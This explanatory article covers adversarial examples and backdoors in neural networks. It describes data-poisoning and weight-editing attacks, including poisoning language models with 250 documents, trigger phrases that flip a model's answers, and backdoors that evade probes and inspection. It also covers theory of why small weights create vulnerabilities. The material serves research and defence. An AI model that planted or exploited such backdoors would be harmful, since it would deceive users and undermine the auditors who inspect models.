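# How many small weights produce backdoors and adversarial vulnerabilities in neural networks

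## Backdoors, adversarial examples and the weights behind them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or an answer. People design its structure, but a training procedure sets the numbers that determine what it computes, called weights or parameters. The procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on a large collection of examples. A small network has a few thousand weights, while the language models behind current chatbots have billions.

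A neural network that does well on almost every input can still fail on a few. Ordinary training leaves many networks so sensitive that a change too slight for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers call an input with such a change an adversarial example. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which makes the network produce the output the attacker wants when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. Both kinds of failure result from the weights, and much of the research is about whether they come from a few weights that an inspector could identify or from the combined effect of many that each look harmless.

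### A network small enough to compute by hand

Take a network that receives the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and outputs a score that should be positive when the left pixel is brighter and negative when the right one is. With x₁ for the left pixel and x₂ for the right, it computes:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁)

score = h₁ − h₂

h₁ and h₂ are neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which here replaces negative numbers with zero. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer. The network has six weights: the 2 and the −1 inside each neuron, and the 1 and the −1 that connect the neurons to the score. If the left pixel is 0.9 and the right one 0.2, then h₁ is 1.6, h₂ is 0 and the score is 1.6, so the network gives the right answer. Larger networks stack many layers, and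 most add a trained constant, the bias, to each neuron's sum.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. If the target score for this input is 1 and the loss is the squared distance from the target, the loss is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight from h₁ to the score drops from 1 to 0.81, and the two weights inside h₁ shift from 2 to 1.89 and from −1 to −1.02. The score falls to 1.21 and the loss to 0.04. The three weights attached to h₂ do not change, because h₂ was zero on this input and no small change to them would affect the score. How much a weight matters depends on the input, and if the two pixels were swapped, those three weights would determine the score.

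Fine-tuning continues this process from already trained weights, usually on a much smaller set of new examples. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, which contains every change that fine-tuning made to the model, including any the model's owner didn't want.

### What ordinary training leaves behind

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in deep networks and named them. They tested the seemingly safe assumption that a tiny change to a picture cannot change its label because it does not change what the picture shows. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change r that would make the network output a chosen wrong label l. In symbols, the procedure minimises ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with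 x + r still a valid image. It found an approximate solution for every network and image they tried. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", though a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

In their comparison, random noise did far less damage than much smaller adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (where pixel values run from 0 to 1) left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, both for a network with hidden layers and for a plain linear classifier. The adversarial changes did more damage because they had the right direction, so testing a network with random noise will rarely reveal the problem.

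Separately trained networks also shared some of these weak points. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data and used changes computed against one to attack the other. At their original strength, the changes raised the second network's error rate only from 2.1% to 5.9%. When they were enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The paper's explanation is little more than a guess that adversarial inputs may be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to practically every ordinary image. The subject is still open enough for new theory. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses essentially the same definition of an adversarial input, which is a natural-looking input that is very close to a real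 one but makes the network give a wrong output.

### What somebody puts there

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examines a different vulnerability, outsourced training. The customer specifies the network's architecture, receives the trained weights and checks their accuracy on images the trainer never had access to. A dishonest trainer would ideally add a second network that detects a trigger and overrides the first. But the customer has fixed the architecture, so the weights that classify ordinary images must also detect the trigger.

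Gu and colleagues added copies of training images with a small bright mark in one corner to a digit classifier's training data, labelled each copy as the next digit up, and trained a standard network on the mixture. Its error rate on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the marked copies. On images with the mark, it gave the planted label more than 99% of the time. They also planted a backdoor in a street-sign classifier, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who tested either network only on clean images would not have found the backdoor, because those images don't contain the trigger.

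Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models", which fairly distinguishes them from backdoors. Someone who uses an adversarial example exploits a weakness left by training and has to search for a change that works, whereas someone who plants a backdoor picks the trigger in advance and can reuse it on many inputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also separates the attacks by timing: adversarial examples are used after deployment, while poisoning happens during training. Backdoor poisoning is the only attack in its classification that requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. The distinction is less clear from a network's behaviour alone. BadNets mentions earlier work on "universal" perturbations, single patterns that mislead a network without a backdoor on many different images, and these behave much like triggers. Gu and colleagues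 also argue that backdoors would remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat them specially.

An attacker can insert a backdoor by changing a network's weights directly or by poisoning its training data, in which case ordinary gradient descent changes the weights. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce garbled text after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text.

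An attacker can also change the weights of a finished model directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (Garg, 2020) searched for weights that kept the old predictions on ordinary inputs but gave a chosen output on triggered ones, with no weight allowed to move more than a fixed distance from its original value. The search succeeded with a very small average relative change. Such a limit pushes an attacker towards many small edits instead of a few large ones, so the result shows that a backdoor can be made of many small edits. It does not show whether backdoors from poisoned data are made this way when no limit is imposed.

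### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models on questions about capital cities in which the user often suggests an answer. An honest model asked for the capital of Peru should answer Lima even when the user suggests Quito. Khilar added a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" to the start of one training example in eight and changed the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the model answers Quito if the phrase is present and Lima otherwise.

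The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Khilar measured it on 96 triggered prompts in which the user's suggestion was wrong, and a working backdoor scored close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered inputs that the model gets right. On 96 such prompts it was about 0.88, where it would have been without the backdoor. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the two as probabilities over a test set:

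clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = y*]

where y is the correct label, T adds the trigger to the input and y* is the label that the attacker wants. In the capital-city model y* is not one fixed answer, since it is whatever the user happened to suggest.

Neither number means much without a comparison. Many language models agree with users too readily, so an attack that only reproduced this tendency would score well. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides controls for models that write computer commands. Models trained on the same data without the poison had an attack success rate of 0.0% at every stage of training. After the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, the poisoned models produced the planted output on 0.0% of ordinary requests and on at most 0.06% of prompts that were copied from the triggered ones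 with the trigger removed.

### Distributed, localised and redundant causes

A failure that "is in the weights" may depend on a few of them or on many. Suppose a model errs whenever an internal score exceeds 4, and a trigger raises that score to 10.

The score of 10 might come from a thousand weights that add 0.01 each. Deleting any one of them only lowers the score to 9.99, so the error stays. Stopping the error would require deleting 600 of them, which would lower the score to 4. Such an error has a distributed cause, meaning that it results from the sum of many weights that each contribute little.

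The cause is instead localised if a single weight adds the whole 10 to the score. Deleting that weight brings the score to 0 and ends the error, while deleting any other weight changes nothing.

Or two weights could each add 5 to the score. Removing either one still leaves a score of 5, so the error remains until both are removed. This cause is redundant, meaning that several sets of weights can each produce the effect on their own.

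Researchers often look for causes by ablation, which means removing or resetting part of a model to see which behaviour changes. Removing one weight at a time would find the single weight of 10 but nothing in the other two models, for different reasons. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such tests systematically miss redundant causes, and that redundancy is very common in neural networks. Part of its evidence is that engineers can prune many weights from a trained model without much loss of performance. A distributed cause is also redundant when it is stronger than the error requires. In the model with a thousand small weights, for example, any 401 of them are enough to cause the error.

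Backdoors vary in how concentrated they are within a network. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish attacks that take over particular neurons from attacks that spread a trigger's effect across layers. The street-sign network in BadNets had groups of neurons in one late layer that were active only when the trigger was present. In a 32-layer language model, Khilar found that no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were.

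### The claims at issue

The broadest claim about these failures is that many small weights jointly cause them. For adversarial examples, this would mean that slightly changing every pixel produces a small effect through each weight, and that these effects add up. For backdoors, it would mean that training or editing spreads the planted behaviour across many weights, each changed only slightly. Those dedicated neurons in the street-sign network are evidence against this as a universal rule, so a useful version of the claim has to state when it holds.

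A related claim is that weights with little average influence can govern rare behaviour. Average influence is how much a weight matters to the loss over a sample of ordinary inputs. Conditional influence is how much it matters on one specified kind of input. The two can differ greatly, as the two-pixel network shows. If every image in the sample had a left pixel more than twice as bright as the right one, h₂ would always be zero and its three weights would appear useless. Yet without them the network could not recognise an image whose right pixel is much brighter than its left. Ordinary samples similarly lack inputs that contain a backdoor's trigger. A low average influence therefore does not prove that a weight is harmless, though this does not show that a backdoor must use such weights.

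The last claim is that standard tests and inspection miss both the joint effect of small weights and the rare importance of weights that seem idle. The BadNets result already supports this for tests on clean data. For inspection, one example is Gaperon-8B, a language model whose makers planted a harmless backdoor during training, so that nine tokens of Latin switch its output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) applied probes, small classifiers that read a property such as language from a model's internal activity. The probes still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, although the signal that would produce the French was already there. Cryptographers have also proved, under certain assumptions, that some backdoors escape every efficient test even when the tester has all the weights.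 However, Khilar recovered a piece of the trigger phrase from the weights for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, without running the suspect models.

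## How small weights add up to an adversarial direction

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel of a picture by a weight, adds up the products and takes the label from the sign of the total. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this simple model to explain how a change that nobody can see might reverse a label. Write w for the list of weights and x for the list of pixels, so that the score is w·x, the sum of all the products. After a change η to the picture, the score is

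w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so it has moved by w·η. Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. The score rises most if every pixel with a positive weight goes up by ε and every pixel with a negative weight goes down by ε, because all the products are then positive. With n weights of average size m, the rise is εmn. A larger picture has more pixels, so the rise can grow with n while the change at each pixel stays as small as before.

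If a score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then changing a pixel by 0.1 changes its product by 0.001. If every pixel moves in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the score rises by 10. If each pixel moves up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.1, because a sum of n random signs grows only with √n. The matched change moves the score a hundred times as far as the random one, although both change every pixel by the same amount. This is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' finding that heavy noise did less damage than a much fainter adversarial change.

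The aligned sum is the simplest example of a distributed cause. Deleting 100 of the weights, or 1%, only lowers the effect from 10 to 9.9. Searching for an unusual weight would also fail, because they are all the same size.

### From linear models to deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear because engineers choose components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. One such component is the ReLU, which replaced negative numbers with zero in the two-pixel network. To test the idea, they calculated how the loss would change with each pixel and then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raised the loss. If the network were strongly nonlinear, one such step should often fail to raise the loss.

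On handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.25 that leaves the digits readable, the step gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed a case in which an ε of 0.007 changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier. To test whether random noise in training would protect the deeper digit network, they added it to the training images. The error rate on adversarial digits was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, so the noise gave practically no protection. Random noise almost never lines up with the weights, so a network trained on it hardly ever sees changes that do.

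A single step can succeed even if the network is not linear along the way. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. In the two-pixel network, the formula for the score changes wherever h₁ or h₂ reaches zero. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked whether pictures and their adversarial versions share a region. It found that they do not, and that the path towards an adversarial picture has significantly more non-linearity than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false. This is right if the assumption is exact linearity, but a network could still cross many region borders and stay nearly linear if its slope changes only a little at each border.

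### Why high dimension alone is not enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised a more basic objection. The movement w·η grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original score w·x, as long as weights and pixels keep the same typical values. Their ratio, which determines whether the label changes, therefore stays constant.

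Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gives about 50 times as many weights, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them fail on 99% of the test digits, Tanay and Griffin needed changes with a norm (the square root of the sum of the squared components) of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones. Both are about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions did not make the classifier more fragile.

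They also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. In every picture, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. After training, the weights on the left half were close to zero and those on the right half were about equal. Changing a picture along the direction of these weights until its label flips turns the right half from black to white, so the picture really belongs to the other class.

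The 10,000-weight example shows where the objection applies. If the pixels have size 1 and their signs are unrelated to those of the weights, the original score is a sum of terms with random signs. It is typically about 1 in size, and an aligned change of just over 0.01 per pixel reverses it. If every pixel agrees in sign with its weight, as in the right half of Tanay and Griffin's pictures, the original score is 100 and each pixel has to change by its full size. Many small weights therefore create a weakness when an attacker's changes can all push the score the same way but the pixels of ordinary inputs do not.

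Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose one input number is 1 or −1 depending on the class, while another always stays within 0.001 of zero. A classifier with weights 1 and 0 and a classifier with weights 1 and 100 give the same labels on all the data, because the second number never contributes more than 0.1. But with the weight of 100, changing that number by slightly more than 0.01 can flip the label. The larger weight has tilted the boundary between the classes until it lies almost flat against the data. In a more general calculation, Tanay and Griffin took a direction with a millionth of the variance of the main one and found that tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed the labels of only 0.2% of the data.

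In the two-number example, one large weight causes all of the vulnerability, so adversarial examples do not always come from many small weights. Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers suggest that strong tilting is a form of overfitting and that a suitable penalty on large weights prevents it. Their results are weaker evidence about deep networks, which they did not analyse in the same way. They note that the change that misleads GoogLeNet resembles fine-grained noise, whereas the change that misleads a linear digit classifier looks roughly like an average image of a 3 minus an average image of a 7.

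### Networks with random weights

Some theories attribute adversarial examples to data whose shape would make every possible classifier vulnerable. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, considered such cases less interesting because people solve the same tasks without this weakness. They looked for the cause in the network and assumed almost nothing about the data. Their networks have random weights, as networks do before training, and each layer has far fewer neurons than the one before it.

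For almost any such network and any fixed input x with d components, following the output's slope from x for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d reverses the output's sign, where ‖x‖ is the norm of x. This estimate ignores logarithmic factors. An input with 10,000 components and a norm of 100 would need a change with a norm of around 1. This is the unrelated-signs case of the 10,000-weight example, proved for a network with several layers.

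Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one straight step suffices. They studied the function

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x)

with N neurons, where wᵢ holds the random weights of neuron i, ψ is a simple function such as the ReLU, and aᵢ is 1 or −1 at random. The input has norm √d. The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

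- The output is of ordinary size, around 1, because the random signs aᵢ make most of the neurons' contributions cancel.
- The gradient of the output, which gives the direction of steepest change, also has a norm of around 1.
- The gradient hardly changes over any distance much shorter than √d.

The function is nearly linear around x, and moving a constant distance down the gradient takes the output through zero. The proof covers networks that are not exponentially wide, and for ReLU networks it also requires somewhat more neurons than input components.

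For ReLU networks, the step can use a direction that does not depend on the input, Σ aᵢwᵢ, which is the signed sum of all the neurons' weights. Each of the N neurons supplies on average 1/N of the effect. Bubeck and colleagues connect this to the universal perturbations found in practice, which are single changes that work on many pictures.

Later proofs relaxed the conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deeper networks with a fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. The slope of a ReLU network can change abruptly at a region border, but the paper proves that within a large ball around the input the total change is small, and smaller in wider networks. So, at least with random weights, a network can respond almost linearly even when the input crosses many linear regions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*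 (2022) extends the two-layer result to other activation functions ψ.

The newest of these results concerns convolutional networks, the usual design for images, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that one gradient step reverses such a network's output with at least 95% probability. For inputs with few components near zero, the step's length is again on the order of ‖x‖/√d. No proof could improve on this order, because even a single neuron with random weights requires a change of that size. The proof applies to smooth versions of the ReLU but not to the ReLU itself, and it assumes a fixed number of layers that do not widen too much.

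These networks are untrained and have no correct answers to begin with, so "adversarial" here only means that a tiny change to the input reverses the output. The theorems show that small random weights are enough to produce this sensitivity, but they leave open whether training removes it, preserves it or replaces it with something else. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, scaled the pictures to a norm of 28, and found adversarial examples for most of them at a distance of a few units. This distance is close to the scale of 1 that the theory gives for random weights, but it does not show that the mechanism is the same.

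### A data model with sparse features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, worked out what training itself contributes, for a two-layer network and a simplified kind of data. Each input has the form

x = Mz + ξ

where M is a fixed collection of d features. A feature is a pattern in the input, which one can picture as an edge or a patch of colour. The list z gives the strength of each feature in this particular input, and ξ is noise, which may be larger than the signal. All the features have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so none of what follows comes from superposition, the overlap of features that share too little space.

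The important assumption is that z is sparse. Only about k of its d entries are nonzero, with k smaller than √d, so k is the number of features in a typical input. The label is the sign of w*·z, where w* gives every feature a positive or negative coefficient of similar size. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, repeat the theory's main formula but mistakenly describe k as the number of image categories. Allen-Zhu and Li's problem has two categories whatever the value of k. Zhou and Pei's description would make the weakness depend on how people label the pictures instead of on how many features each picture contains.

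The theorems hold only up to constant factors and for large d, but an example with all the constants set to 1 shows the rough sizes. Suppose there are 10,000 features and 25 of them appear in each input, each with a strength of 0.2 or −0.2. The signal then has norm 1. The sum of the votes is typically about 1 or −1, because 25 random signs add up to about 5 or −5, and each is multiplied by 0.2.

Without noise, a linear classifier that adds up all 10,000 votes labels every input correctly, but it is extremely fragile. A change of 0.002 along every feature has a norm of only 0.2, yet it moves the score by 20 if it pushes all the votes in the same direction.

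A network can avoid this by ignoring weak signals. Suppose it has one neuron per feature, and each neuron responds only when its feature is stronger than a threshold of 0.1. Changing every feature by 0.002 then has no effect through the 9,975 features that are absent, and the 25 that are present add only 0.05 in total. In general, the linear classifier fails at changes with a norm of about 1/√d (0.01 in this example), while the thresholded network withstands changes almost as large as 1/√k (0.2). So there is a robust network that fits the training data as well as any other.

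### How training builds the dense mixture

Gradient descent finds most of this robust network by itself. Each neuron's weights start out random, so by chance some neurons point slightly more towards one feature than towards any other. That small lead grows during training until each of these neurons responds mainly to its feature. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to winning a lottery, because the random starting weights determine which neuron learns which feature.

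The trouble comes afterwards, when the loss is falling and the network is already becoming accurate. Leaving out small terms, a step of gradient descent moves the weights of a neuron in the direction

average over inputs of [ y · e · a · Mz ]

where y is the label, 1 or −1. The factor e lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for inputs that the network handles badly, and a is 1 if the neuron is active on the input and 0 if it is not. To find out how far the step goes towards Mw*, the sum of all the features weighted by their votes, one replaces Mz in this average with w*·z. By definition y is the sign of w*·z, so y times w*·z can never be negative. Neither can e or a. The average is therefore positive, and each step adds a little of every feature to every neuron that is sometimes active.

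A rough calculation gives the amount. When a neuron is active, its own feature is present with a strength of 0.2, and the label's correlation with that feature is proportional to the square of the strength, 0.04. Any other feature is present in only 25 of 10,000 inputs, so its average squared strength is 0.0001. The neuron thus gains 0.0025 of each other feature for every 1 it gains of its own, and 0.0025 is k/d. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that after training many neurons have weights close to

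wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ w*ₗ Mₗ

up to scaling, constants and some slowly growing factors. Mⱼ is the neuron's own feature and the sum runs over all the others. They call this sum the dense mixture. Its terms are small amounts of features, which need not be small weights on individual pixels, though the two would coincide if every feature were a single pixel.

The calculation does not require the mixture to be useful. If the noise is strong, a classifier that relied on the direction Mw* alone would fail. But each step of gradient descent depends only on whether a direction correlates with the label at that moment, given what the rest of the network already does. Even a network that started with pure features would pick up mixtures if ordinary training continued.

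Ordinary training does not remove them either, because they barely change the neuron's total on clean data. In the example, the mixture has 10,000 terms of 0.0025 each, so its norm is 0.25. A clean input typically contains 25 features, whose signs mostly cancel, and changes the total through the mixture by about 0.0025. A perturbation with a norm of 0.2 along the mixture uses all 10,000 terms with matching signs and changes the total by 0.05, which is 20 times as much, even though the perturbation is only a fifth as large as the signal.

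### From one neuron to the whole score

A shift of 0.05 does not switch off an active neuron, which receives 0.2 from its own feature. But the shifts add up across neurons, because nearly all of them contain the same mixture. Training has pushed them towards the same direction, Mw*, whichever feature each started with. A perturbation along this direction, against the correct label, therefore shifts the 25 active neurons the same way, by 0.05 each and 1.25 in total.

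Each active neuron receives 0.2, and the threshold subtracts 0.1. With random signs, 25 contributions of 0.1 typically add up to a score of about 0.5. This is smaller than the shift the perturbation causes, so the label reverses. With pure neurons, the same perturbation would have moved the score by only 0.05. On an unperturbed input, the mixtures in the 25 neurons together contribute about 0.06 towards the correct label, so a test on clean data would, if anything, make them look beneficial.

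The weakness has no single location, because the effect is a sum across the features inside each neuron and then across the neurons. Removing 1% of the terms from every mixture lowers the effect by 1%. Removing one of the active neurons lowers it from 1.25 to 1.2, which is still far more than is needed for the perturbation to work, and the next input activates a different set of neurons.

The second sum can change the label only if enough neurons are active. If each input contained four features instead of 25, the mixture would have a norm of 0.04, and even a perturbation of norm 0.5 would shift the four active neurons by only 0.08 in total. The typical clean score would still be about 0.5, so the label would stay the same. Allen-Zhu and Li state their main theorem for k = d^0.36, which is about 28 for 10,000 features.

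For data of this kind, they prove that ordinary training brings the error on clean inputs close to zero and the error under small perturbations close to 100%. This holds even with unlimited training data, very long training and a penalty on large weights, so overfitting is not the cause. The harmful direction Mw* depends on the data and the labels, not on the random starting weights, which explains why Szegedy and colleagues saw adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks.

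### What adversarial training reveals about the cause

Adversarial training, the standard defence, computes adversarial versions of the training inputs at every step and trains the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it early on to reduce their digit network's error rate on adversarial inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, it works because perturbed inputs, unlike clean ones, excite the mixtures, so gradient descent removes them. The trained network then resists every perturbation up to a certain size, including kinds that did not occur in training, although its weights change by only a vanishing fraction of their total size. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification because the network keeps its features and loses only the small impurity in each.

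They looked for the same pattern in ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They first trained the whole network adversarially. Then they picked a layer, froze the layers below it and reset the rest to random weights. They trained these upper layers first on ordinary photographs and then adversarially. After the ordinary training, the networks labelled over 80% of clean photographs correctly but 0% of adversarial ones, even though the frozen lower layers came from a robust network. After the adversarial training, accuracy was over 65% on clean photographs and over 42% on adversarial ones.

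Adversarial training barely changed the direction of most neurons' weights, compared with how much ordinary training had changed it from a random start. Allen-Zhu and Li measure this with the cosine of the angle between two sets of weights, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine between a neuron's weights before and after adversarial training was typically at least 0.8, compared with at most 0.2 for ordinary training. These modest changes across many neurons raised robust accuracy from zero to over 42%.

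A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, which leaves 36% of the squared length of the new weights outside the old direction. This is much more than the vanishing change in the theorem, so "barely" describes the theorem better than the experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li also stopped the last stage as soon as accuracy matched that of the first, because the neurons might drift or even swap places with longer training. Stopping early keeps the measured change small. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that adversarial training changed the weights of their network significantly and made them more localised. They compared separately trained networks, whose neurons need not correspond, so their observation does not contradict the smaller change within one network.

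A small change that repairs a failure is good evidence that the failure depended on a small part of the weights, but it does not show that this part is a dense mixture. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training undoes the boundary tilt that Tanay and Griffin described, which would also look like a small correction. The tilt explanation does not apply to the sparse data model, where the signal varies about equally in all directions and so has no low-variance direction for a boundary to tilt along. In that model, the dense direction is dangerous because no ordinary input contains thousands of features at once.

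Allen-Zhu and Li tested this more specifically by expressing adversarial perturbations as combinations of the features of an adversarially trained network and counting how many features each one required. Perturbations against ordinary networks required more features than perturbations against adversarially trained networks, and the latter perturbations looked more like real images. Dense mixtures would produce this result, but a perturbation could require many features for other reasons, such as patterns in the data that predict the label but that people don't notice.

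In theory, removing the mixtures should barely reduce accuracy on clean inputs, because those inputs hardly activate them. This holds in the theoretical model, but accuracy fell much further in an experiment on real images. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained ResNet-34 in the usual way, without freezing layers, it labelled 93.9% of clean photographs correctly. Adversarial training starting from those weights reduced this to 65.5%. On real images, adversarial training evidently also removes something useful or prevents the network from learning it.

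### Where the premises may fail

The proof relies on independent, orthogonal features of similar importance, a label that depends on them in a simple way, a network with one hidden layer, and thresholds that follow a schedule set by hand. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity, and that a theory of deep networks might need purification at several levels. They also note that on some data, such as well-behaved clusters with a linear label, ordinary gradient descent finds the most robust classifier directly, so the structure of the data is part of the cause along with gradient descent.

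Data that fall into many clusters can lead to the same kind of averaging as sparse features. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent on such data gives each neuron of a two-layer network roughly the average of all the cluster centres with the same label. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 components and each of two labels has 50 clusters, with centres of norm 100 at right angles to each other. A perturbation of norm 14 in the direction opposite to this average cancels the neuron's response, because it subtracts a fiftieth of every centre with that label. A network with a separate neuron for each cluster would be much more robust, and could withstand perturbations with norms of the same order as those of the centres.

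Li and colleagues then changed only the labels. When the network is trained to predict the individual cluster rather than just its class, gradient descent learns the centres separately, and the classifier's robustness is within a constant factor of the best possible. They report that more detailed labels also improved robustness on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. This is useful evidence about the cause because the inputs stay the same while the features that correlate with each label change. In both theories, a coarse label makes many unrelated features useful in the same way, and gradient descent adds them together.

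Zhou and Pei (2025) assume dense mixtures and use them to explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy. In their model, each class has two features. Both appear in 60% of examples, only the first in 20%, and only the second in the other 20%. When a network that has learned the first feature trains on clean data, it always benefits from learning the second. In adversarial training, the second feature comes with a mixture that training has not yet purified. On examples that contain both features, this mixture can add more error than the second feature removes elsewhere, in which case training does not favor learning it.

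Whether the network learns the second feature depends on the strength of the mixtures. In Zhou and Pei's example, the feature strength is 1 and the total mixture strength is 3, and learning the second feature raises the error under attack by about 0.15. If the total mixture strength is 1 instead, the same formula gives a decrease of about 0.14, so the network would learn the feature.

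## When features share neurons, and the rival explanation from the data

Allen-Zhu and Li placed all their features at right angles to each other, so a network could read each one without interference from the rest. A layer with m neurons has room for only m such directions, so if a network represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks with overlapping features and found that the overlap made them easier to attack.

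Suppose that each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 in the space of a layer's activity, and that the current input contains it with strength aᵢ. The layer's activity is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Later layers read feature j by multiplying this activity by vⱼ, which gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The product vⱼ·vᵢ is the overlap of two features. It is 0 if they are at right angles, 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. The whole sum is the interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features.

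A layer has features in superposition if it represents n features in m dimensions, with n greater than m, and the network can still approximately recover the strength of each feature. Some of the features must then overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that this condition is common. For example, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes the scores of 1,000 classes from 512 numbers.

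### Five features in two dimensions

Five directions in a plane are furthest apart when they point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each feature then has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an overlap of 0.31, and two nearly opposite features at 144 degrees, with an overlap of −0.81. If x₁ to x₅ are the strengths of the features in order around the pentagon, the reading of feature 1 is

x₁ + 0.31(x₂ + x₅) − 0.81(x₃ + x₄)

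A network can correct for this interference on most inputs. If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 0.31 when it should be zero. A bias of −0.31 corrects this. If only feature 3 is present, the reading is −0.81, which a ReLU replaces with zero. When features 2 and 5 are both present, the reading is 0.62 and the bias removes only half of it. But if each feature independently occurs in a tenth of the inputs, those two occur together in only 1% of them.

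An attacker can produce such combinations deliberately. Raising the two neighbours of feature 1 by 0.1 each adds 0.06 to its reading, and lowering the two opposite features by 0.1 each adds another 0.16. The reading rises by 0.22 in total, although feature 1 itself has not changed. If the five features were at right angles to one another, the same changes would not affect the reading.

The most efficient attack changes all five features in proportion to their coefficients in the formula. A change with a norm of 0.2 then moves the reading by 0.32, compared with 0.2 if there were no overlaps. For directions spread evenly like these, the gain is √(n/m), or √2.5 here, and it grows as the network packs more features into each dimension.

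The overlaps in a pentagon are large, but they can be much smaller in a layer with many dimensions. If 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the average size of an overlap is about 0.025. Suppose an input contains 25 features with strength 1. Their effects on the reading of an absent feature mostly cancel, so the reading usually stays below 0.2. If an attacker then changes each of the other features by only 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its overlap with the absent feature, the reading rises by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.025, or 2.5. Together, these small changes make the absent feature look more than twice as strong as the features that are present, although the change has a norm of 1 and the input a norm of 5.

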